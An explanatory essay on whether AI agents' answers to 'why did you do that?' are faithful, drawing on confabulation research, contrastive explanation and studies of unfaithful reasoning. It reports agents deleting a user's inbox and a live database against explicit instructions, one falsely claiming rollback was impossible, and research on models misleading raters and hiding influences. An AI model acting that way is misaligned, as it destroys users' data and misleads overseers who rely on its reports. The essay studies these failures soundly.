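# Asking an AI agent "Why did you do that?" and "Is there a better way?"

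## What an answer to "Why did you do that?" can be

An AI agent chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to reach a goal someone has given it. Most current agents run on large language models, programs that produce text, and they buy groceries, sort email, book travel and write software. People who hand over such work want to ask the agent why it did something and whether there is a better way, much as they would ask a human assistant. An agent will nearly always reply fluently, but that doesn't show the reply is reliable, because a language model can write a good explanation with or without any information about what happened.

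A small case from November 2026 shows most of the difficulty. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs after his shopping agent put four cartons of 18 in the cart. Smith demanded an explanation and posted a screenshot of the exchange on X. The agent replied that it had no good answer and could not find "any note explaining why I chose 4". It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list. When Smith answered that his list had no line for eggs, the agent dropped the suggestion, wrote that it had added the eggs "without any reason", and took the blame.

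The remark about the missing note was the best of these replies, if the agent had really looked, because it reported only what the agent found in the record. Misreadings like the one the agent described do happen, and Smith could refute this one only because he knew what was on his list. If he had written "eggs" on it, he would probably have accepted the explanation, even though the agent would have had no more basis for it.

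### Traces and explanations

The place to look for such a note is the agent's trace, the stored record of a run: instructions, observations, tool calls, results and any written reasoning. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t the action it takes (a call to a shopping site, say) and o_t what it observes in return. The software around the model can log actions and observations as they occur. The internal state is harder to get at. What a trace usually holds in its place is the reasoning that the model wrote out as it went along, and Chaduvula and colleagues warn that this reasoning is self-reported and can diverge from what drove the behaviour. They recommend lining it up against the logged actions, so that gaps between "said" and "done" come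 to light. A trace therefore mixes two sorts of material, and an entry showing that the agent added four cartons is much better evidence than a sentence in which the model gave its reason for adding them.

A self-explanation is an agent's own statement of why it did something. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names what actually made a difference to the action. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that conflating the two is dangerous. Their example is a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written explanations to produce a text for each of the system's decisions. Readers may find these texts convincing, but the training doesn't guarantee that they describe how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has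 legal consequences.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be wrong and still explain faithfully how it went wrong. An explanation like "I took the first result and did not compare prices" is easy to undervalue because it reflects badly on the agent, but if it is true, it is what the user needs to prevent a repeat.

Smith's agent may have been confabulating when it wrote about the misread list. Confabulation is a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that does not match what produced the action. The word comes from the study of memory disorders. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a patient, Henry, who has been married for 30 years but says it has been four months. Asked how he comes to have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. Without intending to deceive, Henry fills a gap in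 his memory with something that fits what else he knows, then fills the next gap to protect his first answer. The shopping agent, by contrast, gave up its story at the first objection. That is more convenient for the user, but an agent that abandons false accounts so readily may abandon true ones too.

Philosophers disagree about whether a confabulation has to be false. Bortolotti prefers to call it ill-grounded, since a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. So a few correct self-explanations do not show that an agent has a reliable way of arriving at them. The definition says "sincere-sounding" to describe how the text reads while leaving open whether a language model believes anything. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) similarly finds in language models, at most, a "structural analog" of the human condition. Other writers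 use "confabulation" for false output in general, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) does for errors that persist whatever one changes in the prompt or settings.

### Cause, goal, justification, admission

Even an honest respondent has to decide whether "why" means "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction that *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. Both questions apply to an agent's action. The answer to "How come you ordered four cartons?" is a cause, which might be a misread photo, a default quantity or a leftover from an earlier order. The answer to "What for?" is a goal, such as "to restock your kitchen". The goal can be clear while the cause remains unknown, since the goal of restocking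 a kitchen does not explain why the agent ordered as many as 72 eggs.

A justification, Miller notes, explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. But a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she told the public that the tax would reduce obesity, she would be giving a sound justification but concealing why she introduced it.

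Miller also observes that the person explaining and the person asking can want different things. If the explainer wants to win the user's trust, he suggests, a more convincing explanation might sometimes work better than one that is more likely to be true. This seems bad for someone who delegates purchases to an agent. A user who believes a false explanation of the agent's mistake will correct the wrong thing, and the mistake will happen again when the user trusts the agent more than before.

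An answer can also be an admission of error, which agents give readily. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes and then wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The agent accepts blame here, and assigning blame is one of the ordinary uses of explanation. But "carelessness" doesn't identify an event that anyone could look up in a trace. It could refer to a wrong file path, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty script, and each needs a different fix.

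Some evidence suggests that how articulately a model admits a fault is a poor guide to its judgment. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to its author's age and gender. In most sessions she then revealed the truth and asked the model what had led to its assignments. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, with 68 of 114 containing some form of the word "stereotype". Yet when the task included no added context, it had the lowest accuracy of the six (23 per cent, when guessing would give 33) and the highest stated confidence (88 per cent). Claude Fable 5, the most accurate at 94 per cent, used the word in 18 of 96 explanations. Three short texts on one topic cannot support a general rate, and Lee counted words without checking that each use was self-criticism. The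 result does show that a model can describe a bias fluently and still be badly affected by it. It does not show that a model fails to learn from its admission, because each session started afresh.

The same sentence can succeed as one of these kinds of answer and fail as another. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers, building on a 1977 experiment in which people gave reasons for choosing among identical pairs of stockings. Each shopper takes the rightmost of four identical pairs and, when asked why, says it was the brightest.

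- Sylvia believed that the pair was the brightest and chose it for that. Her belief is false, but she has stated the cause of her choice correctly.
- Roberto chose the pair because of where it lay. He is unaware of this, and his answer is a confabulation.
- Swati also chose by position, but she takes the question as a request for a justification. Hers fails, because no pair was brighter than the rest.

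Nobody could tell the three apart by examining the sentence. One would have to know how each choice came about.

Perhaps the pair looked brightest to Sylvia because it lay on the right. Her answer would then be correct about the consideration she acted on but leave out what caused it. Sandis, in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, holds that this is common, and that psychologists have been too quick to treat such answers as confused. The objection is fair and applies to agents too. An agent's answer can be faithful in what it reports and still leave out the factor that a user would most want to fix.

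### Before, during and after

When the user asks affects what the answer can be about. Before the action, the answer describes a plan, which the user can still refuse and can later compare with what the agent did. During the action, the answer has to cover what the agent has done and what remains, and it is of little use unless the agent stops while the user reads it. After the action, the answer describes what happened, and the user may want to use it to repair the damage, prevent a repeat or settle who was at fault.

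*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an incident that went through all of these stages. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her real inbox. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting anyway, and when she told it to stop, it continued until she ran to the computer. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset."

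The reply is a very plain admission, but its account of the cause is doubtful. SmarterArticles suggests that the instruction dropped out when the system compressed a very large inbox to fit the model's working memory. If so, the agent did not knowingly break a rule while it was deleting, because the rule was no longer in its working memory. Sterner wording might help with an agent that disregards instructions, but not with one that loses them. When instructions can be lost, the user needs a safeguard outside the model, such as an email system that refuses to delete anything without a click. Yue's case is not isolated. The same article cites tests by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of runs.

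### An invented example: booking a flight

Real incidents rarely come with a full record, so this example is invented. A user asks an agent to book a flight that arrives before noon and costs at most €250. The first result on the booking site, Flight A, costs €240 and arrives at 10:50. Flight B costs €190 and arrives at 12:10. Flight C, ninth on the list, costs €205 and arrives at 11:05. The agent books A. When the user asks why, the agent answers that A was the cheapest flight arriving before noon.

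The answer is plausible because it covers the deadline and the price, and a user who glances at B will see that it is cheaper but arrives too late, which fits the answer. But the answer is false, because C arrives before noon and costs €35 less than A.

The sentence is roughly right as a statement of the goal, although the user set a maximum price and never asked for the lowest one. It fails as a justification because C was cheaper. The agent could have given the more modest and true justification that A met both conditions, but that would not have been a reason to choose A over C. The facts so far do not show what caused the choice. The agent might have compared the first few flights, wrongly concluded that A was the cheapest before noon, and booked it for that reason. Like Sylvia, it would then be accurately reporting that it acted on a false belief. Or it might have taken the top result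 without comparing anything, in which case its explanation about price is confabulation, like Roberto's. An apology would not help the user tell which of these happened. Asking about cheaper morning flights before the booking could have saved €35, but afterwards a change fee might cancel out the saving.

Anyone who builds or relies on the part of an agent that handles such questions has three jobs. The first is to interpret the question, since "Why did you book A?" may be a request for the cause, a complaint about the price or a way of asking whether something better was available. The second is to base the answer on the trace or a fresh test of the agent's behaviour, so that it doesn't depend on whatever text the model is likely to produce. Builders of early self-explaining programs could do this by consulting stored rules. The third job is to check whether the answer matches what the agent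 does, and whether the user who asked about flight A ever finds out about flight C.

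## Working out what the user is asking

Someone who asks "Why did you book flight A?" usually has an unstated alternative in mind. A contrastive question has the form "Why A rather than B?", where A is what happened and B is the alternative, known as the foil. Miller's review of the social science concludes that why-questions are typically contrastive, even when the foil goes unsaid. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how this causes trouble with a story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. Sutton's answer was true, so checking it for accuracy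 would not have revealed the problem.

Foils also keep explanations short. The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, but even a flight booking has an enormous causal history, including the user's request, the airline's timetable and the layout of the booking site. To choose among these causes, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The user's request is a cause of the booking of A, but it could just as well have led to a booking of C, so it can't explain why the agent chose A over C. A's position at the top of the list might explain that choice, because C was ninth.

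### The questions people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues wanted to know what people ask about the output of an automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They recruited 15 people with no background in planning and showed them animations of three plans. In one, a family of five crossed a river by boat; in another, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages; and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants rewatched each animation and wrote down their questions until they had no more.

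They produced 168 questions, of which 151 (89.9 per cent) were contrastive and local. A local question is about a particular decision in the plan, while a global question is about how the planner decides in general. The researchers sorted the 151 into seven types, which the table describes in simpler words. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each type for the flight agent.

| Type of question | Count | Flight version |
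| --- | --- | --- |
| Why do A, rather than not do it? | 75 | Why did you pay for a seat reservation? |
| Why do A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why did you book A from that list, rather than C? |
| Why not do A? | 17 | Why didn't you ask me first? |
| Why not do A before (or after) B? | 10 | Why didn't you check the baggage rules before paying? |
| Why do A outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 | Why did you book at night, rather than only in the daytime? |
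| Why do A at this time, rather than at least some time earlier or later? | 6 | Why did you book at once, rather than at least an hour later? |
| Why not do A within a certain period? | 2 | Why didn't you search during Monday's sale? |

Of the other 17 questions, 11 began with "what" or "how" and six had nothing to do with planning, such as "Why did the pink square change to green?"

The figure of 90 per cent depends partly on how the questions were counted. In 35 cases the participant had a specific other action in mind. One, for example, asked why the son swapped places with the fisherman when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. When a participant gave no foil, the researchers supplied one, usually the negation of the action. If "Why A?" always counts as "Why A rather than not A?", almost any why-question is contrastive. It is safer to conclude that these people asked "why"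 far more often than "what" or "how". For two of the animations, the researchers had told them to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which probably pushed them towards "why". But they could ask anything about the river crossing, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were why-questions.

It is much less clear that users of language-model agents would ask the same mix of questions. The participants had just watched everything the plan did, so they had little need to ask what had happened. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft, where over 70 per cent of questions were "what" questions, apparently because so much of the game was hidden from view. A user who delegates a booking and comes back to a confirmation email hasn't seen most of what the agent did either. A planner also chooses from a fixed list of actions,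 which limits the possible foils, whereas a language-model agent could have tried another site, written to the airline or given up. The seven types are a good list of questions to listen for, but counts from 15 people watching animations are a poor basis for a builder to choose which ones to support.

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 agents that click and type in websites and apps, interviewed eight practitioners, and gave 20 people booking and shopping tasks to complete with an "agent" that was really a researcher. Their list of what such an agent might have to explain covers its current action, its reasoning, its next step, its overall plan and its status (running, finished or waiting for the user). Users would ask about most of these with what-questions, so a component that could only handle "why" would leave much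 of the list unanswered. Liang and colleagues did not count how often users wanted each explanation.

### The action, the time and the foil

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what a system has to work out from a user's question. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets around a warehouse. A user sees Tom drive away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting and asks, "why doesn't Tom pick it up?" To answer, the system needs the action that the planner chose (Tom drives to another shelf), the state of the warehouse at that point, and the foil (Tom loads the pallet). Users of this system had to select a formal question themselves, because the researchers considered extracting these three items from ordinary language "a significant research challenge".

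Language models have made it much easier to work out what a user is asking. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon with the help of a planner. About half of them could type questions freely, and a small language model worked out the type and topic of each question before passing it on. The researchers checked 100 of these questions by hand, and the model had got both right in 91. A flight agent would probably face harder questions, because participants took 62 per cent of theirs from suggestions the system offered and could only ask about a fixed set of goals.

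An interpreter for the flight agent can look for the same three items, starting with the action, which it should check actually took place. If the user asks why the agent booked an afternoon flight, the agent should point out that flight A lands at 10:50, since giving a reason would confirm the user's mistake. People also correct each other's mistaken questions. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, studied conversations in which one participant told another how an AI had rated their personality based on their taste in music. When a participant asked why they were neurotic, their partner, who could see the score, replied, "no, minus 1,2".

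The action that the user mentions may not be the one that needs explaining. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) works with agents that store their beliefs, goals and preferences explicitly, and assumes that a user who asks "Why X and not F?" has picked out the earliest unexpected action, so the answer can leave out the conditions for the steps before it. That assumption seems right for a user who watched the whole run. But the flight user saw only the booking, and if the agent's mistake was to read only the first few results, the step that needs explaining came before the booking.

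The time matters because only what the agent had seen by then could have influenced it. Suppose C had cost €260 during the search and dropped to €205 an hour later. The answer to "Why not C?" would then be that C was over the limit when the agent chose.

The foil then determines what belongs in the answer. Winikoff treats it as a filter, and shows how it works with an agent that wants coffee and fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

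- the agent wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine in her office, was out
- the agent prefers its own card to a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop

If the user asks "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two parts of the answer remain: the agent had its own card and prefers to use it. When the user names no alternative, Winikoff's method collects every action that could have replaced the one taken and keeps any part of the answer that is relevant to at least one of them.

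For the flight agent, "Why A?" has at least three likely foils.

**Rather than B.** The user may have noticed only that B is cheaper. The answer is that it lands too late.

The user may be asking why the agent chose A **rather than C**. The agent has to admit that C is cheaper and that neither of the user's conditions rules it out. To explain its choice, it also has to find out whether it ever read the ninth result, which it can't learn from the timetable.

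The user may mean "Why did you book the flight rather than asking me first?" and have no complaint about the flight itself. The answer then depends on whether "book a flight" included permission to pay, and whether the agent had a setting that required confirmation. A user who dislikes the answer will want to change that setting, and comparing fares would not help.

The answer about B is true whichever foil the user had in mind, but it would be as useless as Sutton's to a user who was thinking of C. If the agent guesses the foil wrongly, it can also leave out what the user wanted to know. Winikoff tested contrastive answers in an online study with 104 usable responses and six scenarios. People preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. One disappointing contrastive answer explained why a robot had flipped a pancake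 with a spatula rather than by tossing it. The filter had removed the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, and Winikoff suspects that few participants had thought of tossing. Winikoff advises making sure that the foil matches what the user expected, for instance by having the user state it.

### Cause, justification or change

Even when the agent knows the foil, it may not know what the user wants to do with the answer. A user who asks "Why A rather than C?" may want to know the cause in order to prevent a repeat, and then needs to hear whether the agent saw C. If the user has to defend the expense to an employer, it is enough to explain that A met both conditions, although it was not the cheapest flight that did. The user may also be asking because they want to switch to C.

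The wording of a request for a change gives some clue to what the user would give up. Fouilhé and colleagues, who based their question types on interviews at a manufacturing company, distinguish "Can I have this?" from "How can I have this?" They take "can" to mean that the user won't give up anything the plan already achieves, because the human planners they consulted never suggested giving anything up in reply to such a question. In reply to "how", the system may say what the user would have to give up. The same rule works quite well for flights. "Can you find something cheaper?" leaves the noon deadline in place, so the answer is C. If the user asks "How could I fly for under €200?", the agent can reply that B costs €190 but would mean landing at 12:10.

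A question that sounds like an objection may not be one. One of Berman's participants wrote that it was hard to understand what in the music had produced their score for extraversion, and the partner answered, "Yeah, so disagree?" An agent that treats a request for a reason as an objection may abandon a sound choice.

### When to ask back

The agent could avoid most of these guesses by asking what the user meant, but that takes an extra turn and quickly becomes irritating. Needless requests for clarification were among the main errors that Fouilhé and colleagues found in their sample. It is often better to cover the likely readings in one short reply. If the user asks only "Why A?", the flight agent could say: "A met both your conditions. B is cheaper but lands at 12:10. C lands at 11:05 and costs €35 less, so it was the better choice on price." This applies Winikoff's idea for handling unstated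 foils, but only to flights that the user might plausibly want, since a booking site may list hundreds. The reply tells the user about C but doesn't yet explain what caused the agent to choose A.

A clarifying question makes sense when the possible readings call for long or incompatible answers, or when the agent is about to act on its guess. If the user replies "C would have been better", the agent should ask whether to switch and mention any change fee before it cancels anything. How to ask depends on what is unclear. Liang and colleagues distinguish mistakes by the user, missing details, and phrases that could refer to several things on the screen. For "Why that one?", the agent might highlight two flights and let the user tap one. If a detail is missing, such as which of two trips the user means, the agent needs to ask in words.

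### Follow-up questions and "What do you base that on?"

Half of the conversations that Fouilhé and colleagues recorded ended after one question and one answer, but the average was 4.3 turns. Follow-up questions often can't be understood on their own. When "Can you enforce it?" follows "Why can I not visit Alice?", only the earlier question shows what "it" is. The interpreter therefore has to keep the action, time and foil from one turn to the next, and detect when the user has moved on. Some errors in the sample came from treating a question that needed a new calculation as a mere follow-up.

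People can also ask for an explanation of the answer they just received. In one of the medical consultations that Berman analysed, a doctor proposed an X-ray of the patient's lungs. The patient asked why, and the doctor said that her blood oxygen was a little low. She asked how high it was (93 per cent), then what a low level meant and whether it was a sign of poor lung function. Each question was about the doctor's previous answer, and the last one led back to the X-ray, which the doctor wanted in order to see that there was nothing obvious in her lungs. Berman had only 12 medical dialogues and nine relevant chats about the personality ratings, which is enough to identify moves people make but not to estimate how common they are.

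"What do you base that on?" is a follow-up of this kind. The user is now asking for the agent's evidence for something it has just said. Berman, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, separates the particular facts behind a claim from the general rule that connects those facts to the claim, and finds that people usually state one and leave the listener to fill in the other. The flight agent's original answer, that A was the cheapest flight arriving before noon, relies on a list of prices and on the unstated premise that the agent had compared every morning flight. The user's question gives the agent a chance to make that premise explicit. "On the search results" would be too vague, much like the reply of one of Berman's participants that a conclusion came from "your ratings of the music you listened to". "On the first three results", if that is what the record shows, would show the user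 that the agent had not compared every flight.

If the agent has no such information, it should say so. When one participant asked whether particular answers had led to their personality scores, the partner explained that the tool showed only totals. The participant found this made things "a lot clearer", presumably because it ruled out a wrong idea of how the scores were produced.

Asking for the basis of a claim is of little use if the reply is just another claim. Berman recounts that in 2023, lawyers preparing a lawsuit against an airline asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. It replied that, on "double-checking", it had found the case in two legal databases, but the case did not exist.

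## Why an agent's own account of its reasons can be false

People also give confident but false explanations of their own actions. The best-known evidence is the stockings experiment on which Bortolotti based her three shoppers, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs was the best and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

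Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their choices. When asked why they chose something, they rely on a theory of what would normally lead someone to that choice. If that is right, a stranger with the same theory should explain the choice just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in the same year. Students read a job applicant's file in which certain details varied, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at an interview. They rated her on several qualities and estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other students, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates, and for most of the qualities both were wrong.

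Critics thought the conclusion went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that the researchers could see an effect only by comparing groups, which participants couldn't do because each had seen a single version. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that people report what they are attending to quite accurately if they think aloud during a task, but do worse when asked afterwards for causes. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubted that position was the direct cause of the stocking choices. A shopper who works from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse, will usually end up at the right-hand end but would be correct to deny having chosen by position.

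A narrower version of the finding survives these objections. People can often say what they had in mind, but they are much worse at saying what caused their behavior. An agent's written reasoning is a little like thinking aloud, and its reply to a later "Why?" is more like the shoppers' answers, except that the shoppers remembered looking at the stockings, while a language model has only the text that the software around it supplies.

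### What happens when a user asks "Why?"

An agent consists of a language model and a program that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness builds each prompt, calls the tools and keeps track of the state of the task. When the user in the flight example asks "Why did you book A?", the harness assembles a new prompt from the instructions, the conversation and whatever record of the run it has kept, and the model continues that text. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes such an explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". The model writes it the same way it wrote the instruction to book, by predicting one piece of text after another.

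The agent's answer therefore depends a lot on what the harness has kept. Some systems drop the model's reasoning once a turn is over, as OpenAI told developers in its guide to its early reasoning models. Suppose the flight agent had reasoned "first result fits, book it" and the harness dropped that line. The new prompt contains a noon deadline, a limit of €250 and a €240 booking for a flight that lands at 10:50. The agent said "It was the cheapest flight arriving before noon", which is about the best guess anyone could make from this information.

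In a long run, the harness may also replace older material with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary contains only "searched flights; A meets both conditions", flight C is no longer in the prompt, and the model can no longer discover its mistake. A model usually writes the summary too, and if it includes a guessed reason, the guess will look like a recorded fact the next time someone asks.

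The wording of the question becomes part of the text that the model continues. "Why did you choose A?" presupposes that there was a reason, and "Why did you go for the cheapest?" also supplies one, which in this case is false. If the user asks "Was it because you only read the first few results?", an agent that has lost its search results has little evidence against the suggestion and may well agree. The answer could be correct, but only because the user guessed right.

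Training makes a sensible-sounding reply more likely. The model has learned from human writing, in which people explain their purchases by price and quality, and hardly ever by position on a list. Developers then train it further on human ratings of its answers. Raters can see whether an explanation is clear and relevant but not what caused the choice, so plausible explanations can get high ratings whether or not they are accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem. After training on human feedback, a model was no better at answering questions about long texts, but people with limited time to check were 24 percentage points more likely to accept its wrong answers.

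*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* describes this using Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Training favours the lovely ones. In the paper's experiments on compiler settings, where the causes of a program's speed are mostly hidden, models picked changes that worked more often than they correctly explained why the changes worked, by 31 percentage points. In a second task, tuning the settings of a machine-learning program, the causes were easier to observe, and models gave correct explanations more often than they picked changes that worked, by 30 points. Both experiments tested explanations of why an action works rather than why the model chose it. But the explanations read equally well in both tasks, so a reader could not have told correct ones from incorrect ones from the writing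 alone.

An agent can give a false account of its reasons without intending to deceive. If it wrote down its real reason and the harness kept that text, the model will often report the reason correctly.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers can show that an explanation leaves something out by planting an influence themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason in writing before answering. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user said which answer they suspected was right. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent because they followed these hints to wrong answers. The researchers then read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer and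 found that only one mentioned the hint, while the rest gave other reasons for the answer.

Models trained to reason at length mention hints more often, but in 2025 they still left out most of them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared each model's answers with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

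These figures describe particular models and should not be used as a rate for the agents of late 2026. They also cover reasoning the model wrote before it answered, not replies to a later "Why?". But if the reasoning left out an influence, the model can hardly name it in a later reply unless it has some other way of finding it.

There is good reason to doubt that these results apply to all written reasoning. A model can follow a hint like "I think it's (A)" without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is much more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to write out the steps. If so, a user can learn more from an agent's reasoning when it has to combine three timetables to find a connection than in the flight example, where it can take the top result without working anything out.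 Written reasoning is most likely to omit the influence of defaults, list positions and the user's own hunches, which a user would also want to know about.

### Descriptions of a method, a state and a way back

Planted hints show that an explanation leaves something out. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared an explanation with the computation itself by tracing which internal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku were active as it added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

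That explanation justifies the answer 95 and could be used to check the sum, but it is a false account of how the model got the answer. The model learned to add by being trained to predict text, and it learned to describe addition from text in which people explain it. Nothing in its training required the description to match the method. The tracing technique is approximate and was applied here to one small model on a simple task, but this is one of the few cases where anyone has been able to compare a model's account with what happened inside it.

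*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether agents' reports about their current state change when only the wording around them changes. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. With each action, the models rated their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning them to neutral, but it only sent back a message saying that the reset was complete.

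No run succeeded, but after using the tool the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect. Opus 4.5, for instance, lowered its rating by 1.48 points after the supposed reset and not at all after a status check. The soothing description alone was enough to lower the ratings, which still fell by 1.29 points when Szeider made the tool's reply neutral. In two of the four models, the effect persisted after an instruction to treat such language as cosmetic.

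The models chose when to use the tool, and its description recommended it for moments of strain, so some ratings may have been unusually high and about to fall anyway. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Opus 4.5's ratings were still more than 1.3 points lower five actions later. Szeider allows that the description might have changed some internal state, which the models then reported accurately. Either way, the ratings did not track how the task was going. They are not reasons for actions, but anyone who asks a running agent whether it is making progress should be wary, because the answer could also depend on a tool's description.

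Agents can be just as wrong about what a user can still do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, posted on X about an app he was building with Replit's coding agent. The agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. When he asked about recovering the data, it told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked.

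The agent was describing damage here, not explaining a reason, but the mistake probably arose in a similar way. A conversation about a catastrophic deletion makes "it can't be undone" a plausible next sentence, and the agent seems to have written it without trying the rollback. The claim may have sounded more trustworthy because the agent had just admitted fault. A user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. Trying the rollback would have been more reliable than trusting the agent's description of the damage, and either the agent or the user could have done it.

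### Whether models have privileged access

All this would matter less if a model could examine its own workings. A model has privileged access if it has information about those workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. If the flight agent has privileged access, its answer might contain something that a careful reader of the trace could not work out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists privileged access among the field's hypotheses.

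Sarkar argues that models cannot explain themselves. A real explanation of an output would have to draw on what produced it, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text). If the model can't access this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it, "accurately or otherwise". He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they are supposed to describe. He thinks systems should warn users that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against the answer. These arguments can still be useful, since a user deciding whether to keep flight A mostly needs to know whether A is a good choice.

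Sarkar's argument depends on a condition that does not always hold for current models. When the passage in which the model made its choice is still in the prompt, the model has essentially the same activations for that passage as it had the first time. It can use them when producing later words through attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text. So some of the information is available, and experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it. If the harness has replaced the passage with a summary, the model can no longer use those activations, and Sarkar's conclusion looks right.

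Three lines of work report positive results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example whether their answer to a question would begin with a vowel. They also trained other models to predict the same behaviour from records of it. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8 per cent of the time. Nisbett and Bellows made the same kind of comparison with students, but here the model predicting itself was more accurate. The advantage held only for fairly simple tasks.

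Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between items such as flats on behalf of invented characters, using randomly generated weights for features like size and price. The models saw only the choices during this training, not the weights, but could afterwards state the weights with some accuracy. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from common sense.

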